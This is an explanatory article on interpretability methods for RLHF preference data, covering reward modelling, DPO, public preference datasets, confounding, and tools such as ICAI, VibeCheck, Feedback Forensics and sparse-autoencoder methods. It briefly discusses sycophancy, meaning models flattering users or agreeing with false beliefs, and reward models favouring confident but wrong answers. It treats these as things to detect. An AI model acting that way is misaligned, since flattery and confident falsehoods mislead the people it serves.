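# Automatically describing what separates preferred from rejected responses in preference data

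## Preference data and why its content is hard to see

Each entry in a preference dataset, called a preference pair, consists of a prompt, two responses to it and a label marking which response somebody chose. AI developers train chat models on this data through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the models pick up habits from it, including some that nobody meant to teach. Because the labels don't record why a response was chosen, several research groups have developed methods that generate short, plain-language descriptions of how chosen responses differ from rejected ones, such as "use headings and lists" or "refuse the request". How much these descriptions can show about what human feedback rewards depends first on what the data contain.

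### One pair, and how a model learns from it

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) includes a pair of responses to a prompt asking for help understanding US presidential elections. In one, the assistant apologises, admits that it doesn't know and suggests Google. In the other, it confidently explains the Electoral College over several paragraphs and cites a government website, but it says there are 270 electors and that 250 are needed to win, when the true figures are 538 and 270. The pair comes from a hand-written test set, where the apology is labelled as better because it is at least honest. But someone who saw only the label could just as well conclude that the apology was preferred for being shorter or more modest.

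The usual way to learn from such pairs is to train a reward model, which gives any response a score that predicts which of two responses people will choose. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, derives the standard version from the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. Write x for the prompt, y_c for the chosen response, y_r for the rejected one and r for the score. The predicted probability of the observed choice is then

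$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average of −log P over the dataset. A pair has a loss of 0.13 if the model gets it right by two points and 2.13 if it gets it wrong by two points, so confident mistakes influence training the most. The chat model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

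A developer can also skip the separate reward model. In direct preference optimization (DPO) the score in the formula becomes

$$r = \beta \,\big(\log \pi_{\text{new}} - \log \pi_{\text{old}}\big)$$

where π_new is the probability that the chat model in training gives to the response after that prompt, π_old is the probability under a frozen copy from before training, and β sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. The chat model learns straight from the pairs to raise the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Lambert points out that DPO still fits a reward model, only an implicit one.

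Only the difference between the two scores enters the formula. If both responses in a pair are equally polite, politeness adds the same amount to each score and cancels out, so the pair provides no information about whether politeness is preferred.

### The datasets

Leading developers guard their human preference data as a competitive asset, so research on its content leans on public collections. Six of them recur.

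Bai and colleagues at Anthropic gathered HH-RLHF (HH stands for "helpful and harmless") from crowdworkers, who chatted with a model and picked one of two replies at each turn. Chatbot Arena, later LMArena and now Arena, is a public website where visitors put their own questions to two models and vote for the better answer or a tie. PRISM was designed to find disagreement. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) reports that 1,500 people from many countries held 8,011 conversations with language models, many of them on controversial or value-laden subjects. Community Alignment, from Meta, has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in five countries, and *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes how they built it. Stanford Human Preferences consists of Reddit posts and their comments, with no model output, and uses readers' upvotes as labels.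 *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) counts 385,563 entries in it from 18 subject areas. MultiPref, from the Allen Institute for AI, collects several annotators' judgements on each pair.

In many newer collections a language model picks the winner. These six all record choices that people made.

### Three steps, each with its own limits

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, write the making of a dataset as a product of three probabilities:

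$$\Pr(p) \cdot \Pr(r_A, r_B \mid p) \cdot \Pr(y \mid r_A, r_B, p)$$

Somebody supplies a prompt p, somebody or something produces the candidate responses r_A and r_B, and an annotator supplies the label y.

A preference dataset covers only the subjects its prompts raise. If no prompt asks for anything dangerous, the data can't show whether people prefer such requests to be refused. PRISM's organisers steered participants towards topics such as abortion and religion, while visitors to Chatbot Arena choose their own topics.

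The candidate responses further limit which preferences the data can reveal. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, others a secular one. If the model that writes the candidates hardly ever produces the religious reply, no amount of labelling will reveal that difference between people. Zhang and colleagues sampled four responses from each model in the usual way across everyday prompts. On average over the models, at least one of the four leaned towards traditional values only 15% of the time. When they instead asked the model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60%.

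They then ran a training experiment on PRISM's prompts, with a language model as the labeller that always picked the response closer to a given value, such as traditional or secular. With ordinary candidates, the fine-tuned models beat their untrained versions on that value little more often than chance. With the deliberately varied candidates, they won around 70 to 90% of the time. The labelling rule was the same in both cases, so most of the gap must come from the lack of variation in the ordinary candidates. Datasets differ considerably in how much their responses vary. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, measured how close the two responses in a pair are in meaning and found many more near-identical pairs in HH-RLHF than in UltraFeedback, a dataset with machine-written responses and machine-made labels.

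Labels depend on who gives them and what instructions they follow. For HH-RLHF, Bai and colleagues mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" meant. In the half of the project about harm, they asked workers to pick the *more harmful* reply, so the reply that workers didn't pick is the better one. At one stage, about 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. Anthropic's researchers later labelled a sample and agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Shen and colleagues cite agreement of 73% and 76% from comparable projects. Bai and colleagues also discarded the comparisons with the weakest preferences and treated all the others as equal, so the data doesn't distinguish strong preferences from mild ones.

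A label is also relative. As Lambert stresses, the chosen response only has to be better than the one it was shown with, so both may be wrong.

### Measurable and expressed preferences

Movva and colleagues distinguish measurable preferences from expressed ones, which separates the second step from the third. A preference is measurable if the two responses in a dataset's pairs differ in a way that could reveal it. It is expressed if that difference predicts which response annotators chose. Suppose that in many pairs, one reply to a grieving user is religious and the other is secular. The preference between religious and secular replies is then measurable. If annotators choose the secular reply more often, a preference for secular replies is also expressed. If both replies in every pair are secular, the preference is neither measurable nor expressed, even if annotators hold one.

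A difference between responses can be common and still barely affect which one people prefer. Movva and colleagues find that in about 12% of pairs in the Community Alignment dataset, one response makes its answer depend on the reader's circumstances while the other gives a firm recommendation. They find that this difference changes a response's chance of being chosen by about one percentage point.

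Finding measurable preferences requires no labels, so a developer can look for them before paying annotators and write new candidate responses if the important differences are missing.

### Why anyone wants descriptions

A good reward model can predict which response a person will prefer, but its output is a number that gives no insight into why, which is the problem Movva and colleagues start from. A developer who looked only at the model's accuracy could also miss a great deal of bad labelling. When Shen and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses in 30% of the training pairs of four datasets, the resulting reward models still reached between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy.

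*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difficulty to the form of the data, which records which response was preferred but not why. Reading all 169,352 comparisons in HH-RLHF to infer the reasons would take a full-time reader about 70 weeks at one minute each. Many pairs need longer than a minute, and the reader would still have to work out which of many impressions held across the whole dataset.

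Researchers can instead list traits in advance and test each one. This works well for traits they already suspect matter, but it misses any they did not think to list. Automatic description is meant to find those.

### Length, flattery and confidence

Three suspected differences between preferred and rejected responses are familiar enough to serve as test cases for any method: length, flattery and confidence. Annotators in many datasets tend to choose the longer response. Flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, means praising users or agreeing with their stated beliefs at the expense of the truth. Confidence is the assured tone of the election answer, whether or not the content deserves it.

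Length, confidence and flattery are not equally easy to detect. A program can measure length by counting words. Confidence takes some reading, but it mostly shows in the response itself. Flattery often depends on what the user said first, since "yes, that's right" flatters only a person who was wrong, so a method that looks at the two responses without the prompt may miss it. Lambert writes that verbosity is easier to detect and correct during data collection than sycophancy, which comes from human leanings that labelling instructions seldom cover. In many projects the person who wrote the prompt also chooses the preferred response, and Lambert repeats a question he credits to the researcher John Schulman, whether someone else should choose. As for confidence, Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that lying is not helpful but did not expect them to check many facts, and the workers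 often preferred responses with web links that led nowhere.

The three also tend to occur together, which creates the field's main statistical problem, confounding, in which a feature appears to be preferred because it occurs with another feature that is. In an invented dataset of 1,000 pairs, one response in each pair is more confident than the other, and the confident response wins 56% of the time. This looks like a modest preference for confidence, but splitting the pairs by length can show whether length accounts for it.

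| | Pairs | Confident response wins | Longer response wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident response is the longer one | 800 | 480 (60%) | 480 (60%) |
| Confident response is the shorter one | 200 | 80 (40%) | 120 (60%) |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 560 (56%) | 600 (60%) |

The longer response wins 60% of the time in both groups, so confidence predicts nothing beyond what length already does. Confident responses won 56% of the time overall only because they were usually the longer ones. If the confident response had won 65% of the time in the first group and 45% in the second, it would have done five points better in each than length alone predicts, which would have been evidence of a separate preference for confidence.

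Movva and colleagues do the same thing with a regression, which estimates the effect of each feature while holding the difference in word count fixed. But all the information that separates the two traits comes from the 200 pairs in which the confident response is the shorter one. With so few pairs, the 40% has a margin of error of about seven points either way, which is enough to hide a small effect. If the confident response were the longer one in all 1,000 pairs, no analysis of the labels could tell the traits apart. A regression also can't hold fixed traits that nobody has measured, and confident responses may also be more specific or stick closer to the question.

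### Three different questions

The invented dataset also shows why it helps to separate three questions: what differs in the data, what the annotators responded to, and what a model will learn. The responses in every pair differ in confidence. Judging by the table, the annotators responded to length, but rewriting a response so that only its confidence changes and asking people to choose again would give firmer evidence. A model might still learn confidence from the data, since that trait goes with the winner 56% of the time and, as Movva and colleagues note, a model can pick up a feature that didn't cause anyone's choice.

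Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Bai and colleagues gave the election pair to reward models trained on their crowdworkers' choices, and the models strongly preferred the confident, wrong answer. This is evidence of what the models had learned, but it does not establish that the crowdworkers rewarded confident errors. The models had trained only on machine-written responses, and the researchers suspect that a passage written by a person may have been unlike anything the models had scored before.

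## Methods that ask a language model to propose and check descriptions

The most direct way to describe how the two sides of a dataset differ is to show a language model a few examples from each side, ask it for differences, and test each answer on many more examples. Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) built this propose-and-check procedure in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* to compare any two collections of text, such as last year's tweets and this year's. It was later applied to human feedback.

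### Two collections of text

Call the collections D₀ and D₁, and let s be a candidate description such as "is longer in sentence length". Zhong and colleagues define h_s(x₁, x₀) as 1 if people would consider the text x₁ more s than the text x₀, and as 0 otherwise. They look for the description with the highest classification accuracy:

$$\mathrm{CA}(h_s) = \mathbb{E}_{x_0 \sim D_0,\; x_1 \sim D_1}\big[h_s(x_1, x_0)\big]$$

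This is the probability that s picks out the text from D₁, given one random text from each collection. A description unrelated to the difference should score about 50%.

Nobody can try every possible sentence, and paying people to judge each candidate is expensive, so language models both propose the descriptions and check them. The proposer was GPT-3, an early OpenAI model that could read only about 2,000 word fragments at once, which left room for five samples from each group. The prompt ended in an unfinished sentence comparing the two groups, and GPT-3 completed it. Because so few samples fit, the researchers chose them using a small classifier trained to tell the groups apart. They drew samples from the 5% it was most confident about, then from the top 20%, then from everything. Ten random sets at each of these three levels, with two completions per set, gave 60 candidates.

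A second model, the question-answering system UnifiedQA, acted as verifier. It read one text from each collection and answered a question such as whether text A is more positive than text B. A model of this kind may lean towards "yes" or towards whichever text comes first, so the researchers asked twice, with the texts swapped. With V = 1 for "yes" and V = 0 for "no", the corrected score is

$$\hat h_s(x_1,x_0) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(V(s,x_1,x_0) - V(s,x_0,x_1) + 1\big)$$

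"Yes" followed by "no" scores 1, "no" followed by "yes" scores 0, and the same answer both times scores ½, the average score for random guessing. The system averaged this score over 400 random pairs for each candidate and returned the five best. With this check, a smaller, untuned GPT-3 produced a close description for 17 of 54 classification tasks with known answers, up from 4 without it.

The method could also find differences that its users had overlooked. Several research groups had used a dataset called SUBJ to test whether models can tell subjective from objective sentences. The method described one side as film plot summaries and the other as quotes from film reviews, which is how the dataset's makers had collected the sentences.

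Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, extended the method into a system called D5. Its user states a goal, for example to compare the side effects of two drugs from patients' reports, and the goal goes into the proposer's prompt. Proposed descriptions were relevant 31% more often with the goal than without it. Each description is now a statement about a single text, such as "mentions feelings of paranoia", and its validity is

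$$V(h) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_A}[T(h,x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_B}[T(h,x)]$$

where T is the certainty, from 0 to 1, that the statement is true of the text. If 30% of the reports on drug A clearly mention paranoia and 10% of those on drug B do, the validity is 0.2. Human or model evaluators rate relevance separately, as 2, 1 or 0, because a description can be true and useless. Highly graded essays "achieve higher scores" by definition, which is no help to someone studying their style.

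D5 also splits each collection into an exploration half and a validation half. The system proposes 60 descriptions from the exploration half, estimates their validity on that half with a language model in place of human raters, and drops any whose difference fails a significance test at p = 0.001. At that threshold, 60 descriptions with no real difference behind them would produce at least one false discovery in about 6% of runs. However, the test uses the same half that the proposer's examples came from, which slightly favors the proposals. The validation half, which the system never reads, is for evaluators to check the surviving descriptions. Zhong and colleagues warn that even a valid discovery is a correlation and may not be causal.

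### From collections to pairs

A preference dataset also contains two collections, the chosen responses and the rejected ones, but treating them separately discards the information about which responses belong together. Suppose half the prompts ask for code and get long answers, half ask for a fact and get short ones, and people always choose the slightly longer answer in a pair. Within pairs, "is longer" always picks the chosen response. If chosen and rejected responses are instead matched at random, half of the comparisons set code against a fact. "Is longer" is right in only half of those, so its overall accuracy can't exceed 75%. Comparing within pairs holds the prompt fixed, and with it the subject and much of the length and format.

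Preference labels also differ from labels such as the year of a tweet, because "chosen" records somebody's judgement rather than a fact. Anthropic's researchers agreed with only 63% of the crowdworkers' labels in HH-RLHF, so even a perfect account of the researchers' reasons would have predicted only that share.

### Inverse Constitutional AI

Constitutional AI is a training method in which a language model judges responses by a written list of principles, called a constitution. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reverse it: they start from the judgements and look for the list. Formally, they want

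$$\arg\max_{c}\; \big\{\, \mathrm{agreement}\big(p_o,\; p_M(c)\big) \;:\; |c| \le n \,\big\}$$

Here p_o stands for the original choices, p_M(c) for the choices that a language model M makes when it follows the constitution c, and n for the largest number of principles allowed. Agreement is the share of pairs on which the two match. Measured on pairs that played no part in writing the constitution, this share is its reconstruction accuracy. The algorithm, ICAI for short, approximates the objective in five steps:

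1. Generate. A language model reads one pair, including the label, and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". By default it does this with two differently worded prompts and writes several principles for each.
2. Cluster. Different pairs often yield nearly the same principle. The program represents each principle as a vector that captures its meaning, and sorts the vectors into k groups with a standard algorithm, k-means.
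3. Subsample. The program picks one principle at random from each group.
4. Test. A language model goes through the pairs and decides for each principle whether it favours the first response, favours the second or is not relevant. A language model in this role is called an LLM judge.
5. Filter. The program drops principles that don't help to predict the choices and those that apply to less than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by the number of correct votes minus the number of incorrect ones and keeps the top n.

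Testing and filtering contribute the most. When Findeis and colleagues removed those two steps, performance fell on every dataset they tried, while removing the deduplication steps helped on some and hurt on others. They also found that k must not be too small, because a good principle that is not drawn at random in step 3 is never tested. *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) traces a related problem to step 1. Many principles fitted only the pair they came from, and one of these could be drawn to represent a whole group. The paper proposes choosing the principle closest to the centre of each group instead.

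The objective scores a whole list, but step 5 ranks principles one at a time, so the top five may all predict the same pairs correctly. An optional second round of clustering reduces this overlap. Clifford and colleagues build the list by repeatedly adding the principle that most improves the list's majority vote, which favours principles that correct each other's mistakes. They also point out that a list of principles is not yet a rule for making decisions. If "be concise" favours one response and "give examples" favours the other, the model applying the list has to choose between them, so agreement measures the list and the model together.

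ICAI can run on very little data, which is convenient but makes it easier for a worthless principle to fit by luck. On AlpacaEval, where four people labelled each of the 648 pairs, Findeis and colleagues mostly wrote constitutions from 65 pairs and tested them on 65 others. The separate test pairs are essential. If 40 worthless principles applied to all 65 pairs and each was right half the time on average, the best would be right on about 63% of the pairs by luck alone. Two Chatbot Arena users had left only 9 and 12 votes, too few to set any aside for testing. The researchers wrote three principles for each user and measured the fit on the same votes, so a good fit is weak evidence of what the user wanted.

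### VibeCheck

*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) instead examines how two particular models differ and whether people care about the differences. Its descriptions, called vibes, are scales with two named ends, such as tone from formal to friendly.

GPT-4o reads two models' answers to five prompts at a time and lists the scales on which the answers differ. After 20 prompts, the program condenses the lists to the most common scales. Two LLM judges, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-70b, then compare the models' answers to many more prompts on each scale. A pair scores 1 on a scale if model A's answer is higher, −1 if it is lower, and 0 if the answers are equal or the scale doesn't apply. Each judge sees each pair in both orders, and a verdict that changes with the order counts as 0.

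A useful vibe has to meet three criteria. It is well-defined if the two judges agree about it. The program measures this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and discards vibes below 0.2. A vibe is differentiating if one model's answers are consistently higher:

$$\mathrm{separability}(\nu) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{p \in D} \nu(p, o_A, o_B)$$

where ν is the score of −1, 0 or 1, p is a prompt in the dataset D, and o_A and o_B are the two answers. If model A's answer is friendlier on 30 of 100 prompts and less friendly on 20, the separability is 0.1. The program discards vibes below 0.05. Finally, a vibe is user-aligned if it helps to predict which answer people preferred. To measure this, the program fits a logistic regression that predicts the preferred answer from all the vibes together. This can separate length from confidence, but only if VibeCheck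 has found both.

A second regression uses the same scores to predict which model wrote which answer. The program sends the pairs that this regression gets wrong back to GPT-4o and asks for new scales that might distinguish those answers. It normally runs three rounds. Dunlap and colleagues found no further scales that reduced the errors much after three to five rounds.

The loop therefore looks for properties that identify which model wrote a response, and uses preferences only afterwards. The filter doesn't test user alignment either. Dunlap and colleagues assume it at that point because the prompt has asked for differences that are informative to people. Suppose that each of two models gives the only correct answer on half of the prompts and that users always vote for the correct answer. Correctness decides every vote, but its separability is 0, so VibeCheck would discard it. The method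 is better suited to comparing two models than to finding out what annotators reward.

### Feedback Forensics and its strength metric

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) turns ICAI into a toolkit that scores traits individually instead of combining them into a constitution. Users can have ICAI discover the traits or use a list of 40 that the researchers compiled from the literature, online discussions and the output of ICAI and VibeCheck. The list includes "is more verbose", "makes more confident statements" and several forms of flattery, such as "compliments the user's question or prompt" and "agrees with user even if factually incorrect".

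A fixed list makes results comparable. Findeis and colleagues ran ICAI and VibeCheck on 1,000 pairs from MultiPref, once with expert labels and once with non-expert labels. Neither tool returned any trait with the same wording in both runs. ICAI produced "provides more detailed explanations" for the experts and "provides a more detailed analysis" for the non-experts, and we can't tell from the wording whether the two groups wanted different things.

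For each trait, an LLM judge picks the response that shows more of it, or answers "both" or "neither". The share of pairs in which it picks one response is the trait's coverage, which the researchers call relevance. On those pairs, the toolkit compares the judge's picks with people's choices:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad \text{strength} = \kappa \times \text{coverage}$$

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. Suppose one response is more polite in 500 of 1,000 pairs, and people chose the more polite one in 300 of those 500. Agreement is 60% and chance would give 50%, so κ = (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2. Coverage is 0.5, so strength is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Strength ranges from −1 to 1, and a negative value means people tended to choose the response with less of the trait.

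The toolkit fixes p_e at 0.5 because it shuffles the responses before the judge sees them. The usual formula for kappa estimates p_e from how often each annotator picks the first or the second response, which distorts the result when a dataset stores preferred responses in one position more often than the other. In MultiPref, 77% of the labels favor the second response, so the usual estimate would shrink the strength of "is more concise" from −0.29 to −0.06 only because of storage order.

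When p_e is 0.5, strength equals agreements minus disagreements, divided by the total number of pairs. In the example, this is (300 − 200)/1,000, or 0.1. ICAI ranks its principles by the same difference, without the division. VibeCheck calculates separability the same way as strength, but uses which model wrote each response in place of people's choices. The order-swapped score from 2022 is also equivalent, but uses a scale from 0 to 1, so a strength of 0.1 becomes 0.55. The methods therefore differ mainly in where they get their descriptions and which pairs they test them on.

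A single number like strength mixes how common a trait is with how much it matters. A trait that appears in 10% of pairs but decides every one of them also has a strength of 0.1. The judge found one response more offensive than the other in just 70 of 10,000 sampled pairs from Chatbot Arena. People usually chose the more offensive response in those pairs (κ = 0.74), but the trait's strength was 0.005. Findeis and colleagues rank by strength because they expect most users to care about common traits. A developer worried about rare harms would want to look at κ and coverage separately.

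Strength doesn't correct for confounding either. In the previous section's invented dataset, where confident responses won 56% of the time only because of their length, confidence would still have a strength of 0.12. With 1,000 pairs, it would also pass the toolkit's significance test, which checks only whether agreement is better than chance.

### A reason for every choice

Some researchers rely more on the explanations a model gives for individual choices. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) showed GPT-4o one Chatbot Arena vote at a time, 18,319 in all, and asked which preferences could explain each. The answers contained 4,469 distinct preferences. GPT-4o sorted these into 230 categories, and the researchers kept the 21 that appeared in at least 1% of the votes.

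This procedure proposes descriptions but doesn't check them against the labels. GPT-4o listed thoroughness as a reason in 39% of the votes and conciseness in 15%. These figures measure how often the model gave each reason, not how often the more thorough or more concise response won. A model can attribute a long answer's win to thoroughness and a short answer's win to conciseness even if length made no difference to the voter.

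Vodrahalli and colleagues asked 50 people to assess the reasons. Each saw 20 pairs, learned which response had won, and ticked the likely reasons from a list of six. More than 70% of the time, they ticked the reason GPT-4o had given, far more often than they ticked a reason drawn at random from the whole dataset. But the raters, like GPT-4o, were explaining other people's votes after seeing the outcome, so their agreement shows that the reasons are plausible to a reader but doesn't show that the voters had them in mind.

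Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic ICAI*, think that a single explanation misses much of what goes into a complex choice. They have a language model debate each comparison as several personas with competing reasons, then derive principles from the debate. They apply the principles with either an LLM judge or a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that shows how the principles combine. On two collections of creative writing, this predicted preferences better on average than the principle-based methods they compared it with. This result gives some support to the principles, but the debate is still a model's reconstruction of what people might have thought.

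### Weak points in the design

Checking can only reject descriptions that have been proposed, so much depends on what the proposer reads. A difference that occurs in one pair out of 20 will appear in only 23% of batches of five pairs. Weak tendencies are also hard to detect. If the longer response wins 55% of the time, the shorter one will still win most of the pairs in 41% of batches of five. GPT-3 couldn't fit more examples in its input, but GPT-4o can read many times as much, so VibeCheck's small batches are a design choice. ICAI's proposer covers every pair in the training sample, so it is more likely to encounter a rare difference, but it reads the pairs one at a time and can't detect a pattern across them.

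Showing the proposer the label and hiding it both have drawbacks. ICAI shows it, which can lead the proposer to make up a reason that fits the outcome. Testing each principle on other pairs catches many of these reasons, since "select the longer response" and "select the shorter response" can't both predict the same choices. But testing can't establish that the annotators used a principle that fits. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that several different constitutions may fit a dataset equally well. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) compares an ICAI constitution with one that draws on reasons people stated themselves. One participant found the ICAI constitution more focused on style and the other more focused on ethics.

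VibeCheck's proposer looks for differences between the models without starting from people's votes, so its findings depend more on which differences it tends to pick out. Dunlap and colleagues tested it on questions that both people and ChatGPT had answered, for which 200 human annotators had already described the differences. GPT-4o found most of what the annotators had found, but it missed that ChatGPT may make up facts and takes questions too literally. The researchers suspect that GPT-4o overlooked these faults because GPT models share them. This matters particularly for confidence as a test case, because a proposer that fails to detect invented facts may describe a confident falsehood as a detailed answer. Showing a model which response is labeled as preferred can reduce the effect of its existing biases. When Findeis and colleagues reversed every label in AlpacaEval, GPT-4o wrote constitutions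 that helped it predict the reversed choices.

A final difficulty arises when one model, or two from the same family, both propose and judge descriptions. Suppose a model rates any answer with bullet points as clearer. It will propose "is clearer" when such answers win, then judge those answers to be clearer. The description will predict people's choices quite well, but it will be detecting bullet points rather than clarity. VibeCheck uses a second judge from a different company, which helps only if the two models don't share the same bias.

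Feedback Forensics uses a fixed list of traits, but it depends on a judge in the same way. In the Chatbot Arena data, its judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, tended to mark the same responses as more factually correct, more verbose, better structured and more confident. Findeis and colleagues think these traits often do occur together, but that the model may exaggerate the links. Two of the researchers labelled 101 pairs without seeing the judge's answers. Where both they and the judge marked a trait as applicable, the judge picked the same response as they did 95% of the time for verbosity, 84% for confidence and only 64% for factual correctness. If the method finds that people prefer correct answers, that could be partly because the judge marks long, confident answers as correct.

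## Methods that find differences numerically and name them afterwards

A propose-and-check method can only report differences that a language model has proposed, usually after reading a few examples. Other methods start with a numerical procedure that searches the whole dataset for directions along which the texts vary. A language model then reads examples of each direction and suggests a name for it. These methods can find differences that no language model would have proposed, provided that the numerical representation of the texts captures them.

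### Embeddings and sparse autoencoders

An embedding model converts a text into a fixed-length list of numbers, called an embedding, and gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The two main methods below rely on OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which produces 1,536 numbers for each text. Simple statistical models can predict a good deal from an embedding, but people can't read one, because a trait such as politeness affects many of the numbers, and each number also depends on the text's subject, its format and much else.

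A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites an embedding in a more readable form. Its encoder turns the embedding e into a list z of M feature values, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder tries to rebuild the embedding from that list:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(e - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}})\big), \qquad \hat e = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

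TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the others to zero, and ReLU sets any negative value to zero. Training adjusts the matrices W and the vectors b to minimize the squared distance between e and ê. Each feature has its own learned direction in the space of embeddings, so the rebuilt embedding is a weighted sum of a few of these directions.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* why this tends to produce readable features. Each text contains only a few of the many concepts in a dataset. A restaurant review, for example, might mention only the price and a rude waiter. If the network can use only a handful of directions per text, it rebuilds the embeddings best when each direction corresponds to something that texts commonly have or lack. Training doesn't guarantee this, however, and some features never get a clear meaning.

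Sparse autoencoders have a mixed record. Peng and colleagues describe two large evaluations in which simpler methods were better at detecting a concept the researcher had named in advance. In one, which covered 113 classification tasks, a classifier that used the autoencoder's features did no better than one that used the language model's own internal numbers. This is expected, because the features are computed from those numbers and can't contain more information than they do. Peng and colleagues, some of whom developed the methods described below, argue that autoencoders are better suited to listing concepts that nobody has specified. An unreliable feature also does less harm in that role, because once it has suggested a description, a researcher can check the data for the description directly, without using the feature.

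### HypotheSAEs

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduced HypotheSAEs, the forerunner of the work on preference data. The method finds what in any collection of texts predicts an outcome, such as the party of a speaker in Congress. It follows *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Ye and colleagues, 2024) in training the autoencoder directly on text embeddings. A lasso regression then predicts the outcome from all the features but penalises large coefficients, so that many shrink to exactly zero. The program adjusts the penalty until the desired number of features is left, for example 20. GPT-4o then reads ten texts that activate a feature strongly and ten that activate it weakly, and names the concept that separates them.

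One of HypotheSAEs' test datasets resembles preference data. The website Upworthy randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same article and counted clicks. HypotheSAEs found, among other things, that headlines mentioning surprise or shock drew more clicks and headlines with a question for the reader drew fewer.

The language model reads a few hundred texts for each feature rather than the whole dataset. For 200,000 restaurant reviews, Movva and colleagues put this at about $1 and 20 minutes. Two rival methods that have a language model test each description on every text would need more than $500 and 78 hours. On three real datasets, 45 of the cheaper method's 60 descriptions helped predict the outcome in new texts, compared with 24 for the best rival.

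Selecting features before naming them does carry a risk, which is that a feature may predict the outcome while its name does not. The HypotheSAEs paper sets a limit on this loss. Let Z be 1 when the feature is active in a text, let Ẑ be 1 when the description fits the text, and let Y be the outcome on a scale from 0 to 1. The predictiveness S is the gap in average outcome between texts with and without the property:

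$$S(Z) = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z=1] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z=0]\,\big|$$

$$S(\hat Z) \;\ge\; S(Z) - \delta, \qquad \delta = \frac{1 - \min\{\text{precision},\, \text{recall}\}}{\min\{\Pr[\hat Z = 0],\, \Pr[Z = 0]\}}$$

Precision is the share of texts fitting the description in which the feature is active, and recall is the share of texts with the feature active that fit the description. Suppose headlines with a feature beat their rivals 30 percentage points more often than headlines without it. If precision and recall are both 90%, and the feature and the description are each absent from 80% of headlines, then δ = 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. Headlines that fit the description must then win at least 17.5 points more often than headlines that don't. If precision falls to 75%, δ exceeds 0.3 and the formula no longer guarantees any gap.

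Real names are often no better than that, so an experiment on the restaurant reviews is more informative than the formula. GPT-4o wrote ten candidate names for each of 20 features, and the researchers compared the best-matching name for each feature with the worst-matching one. The best-matching name predicted ratings better for 17 of the 20 features. For one feature, the best-matching name was about disputes over bills and refunds, which were associated with low ratings, while the worst-matching name was about restaurants responding to a problem and had no significant relation to ratings.

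The same approach can describe how models differ. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) report in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* that Grok-4 asks users for more context much more often than GPT-5 does. Another of their descriptions identifies responses with garbled characters, an oddity that a language model might easily overlook if asked for meaningful differences.

### From response pairs to signed features

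Movva and colleagues adapted the approach to preference data in What's In My Human Feedback, or WIMHF. HypotheSAEs had encoded each Upworthy headline separately and subtracted the feature values afterwards. WIMHF subtracts the embeddings of the two responses first and trains the autoencoder on the result:

$$e_\Delta = e_{r_A} - e_{r_B}$$

Anything the two responses share, such as a subject set by the prompt, largely cancels out, so the features describe how the responses differ more than what they are about. This step needs no labels, so it can also use pairs that annotators called a tie.

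Each dataset gets its own autoencoder with 32 features, about four of which are active in an average pair. The number varies because the program applies the limit to each batch as a whole. In a batch of 100 pairs, it keeps the 400 strongest values, so a pair may use seven features if its responses are very different and only one if they are similar. Training also requires the first eight features to rebuild the embeddings reasonably well without the other 24, which encourages the network to learn some broad differences as well as narrow ones.

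The default of 32 features is very small compared with the 4,096 that HypotheSAEs used for speeches in Congress, or the tens of thousands needed for autoencoders trained on the internal activations of language models. Movva and colleagues found that larger sets did not predict choices any better and contained a larger share of duplicates and poorly described features, but they also contained more distinct features overall. On Community Alignment, 32 features gave 24 distinct descriptions and 128 features gave 72. The default setting may therefore miss uncommon differences between responses.

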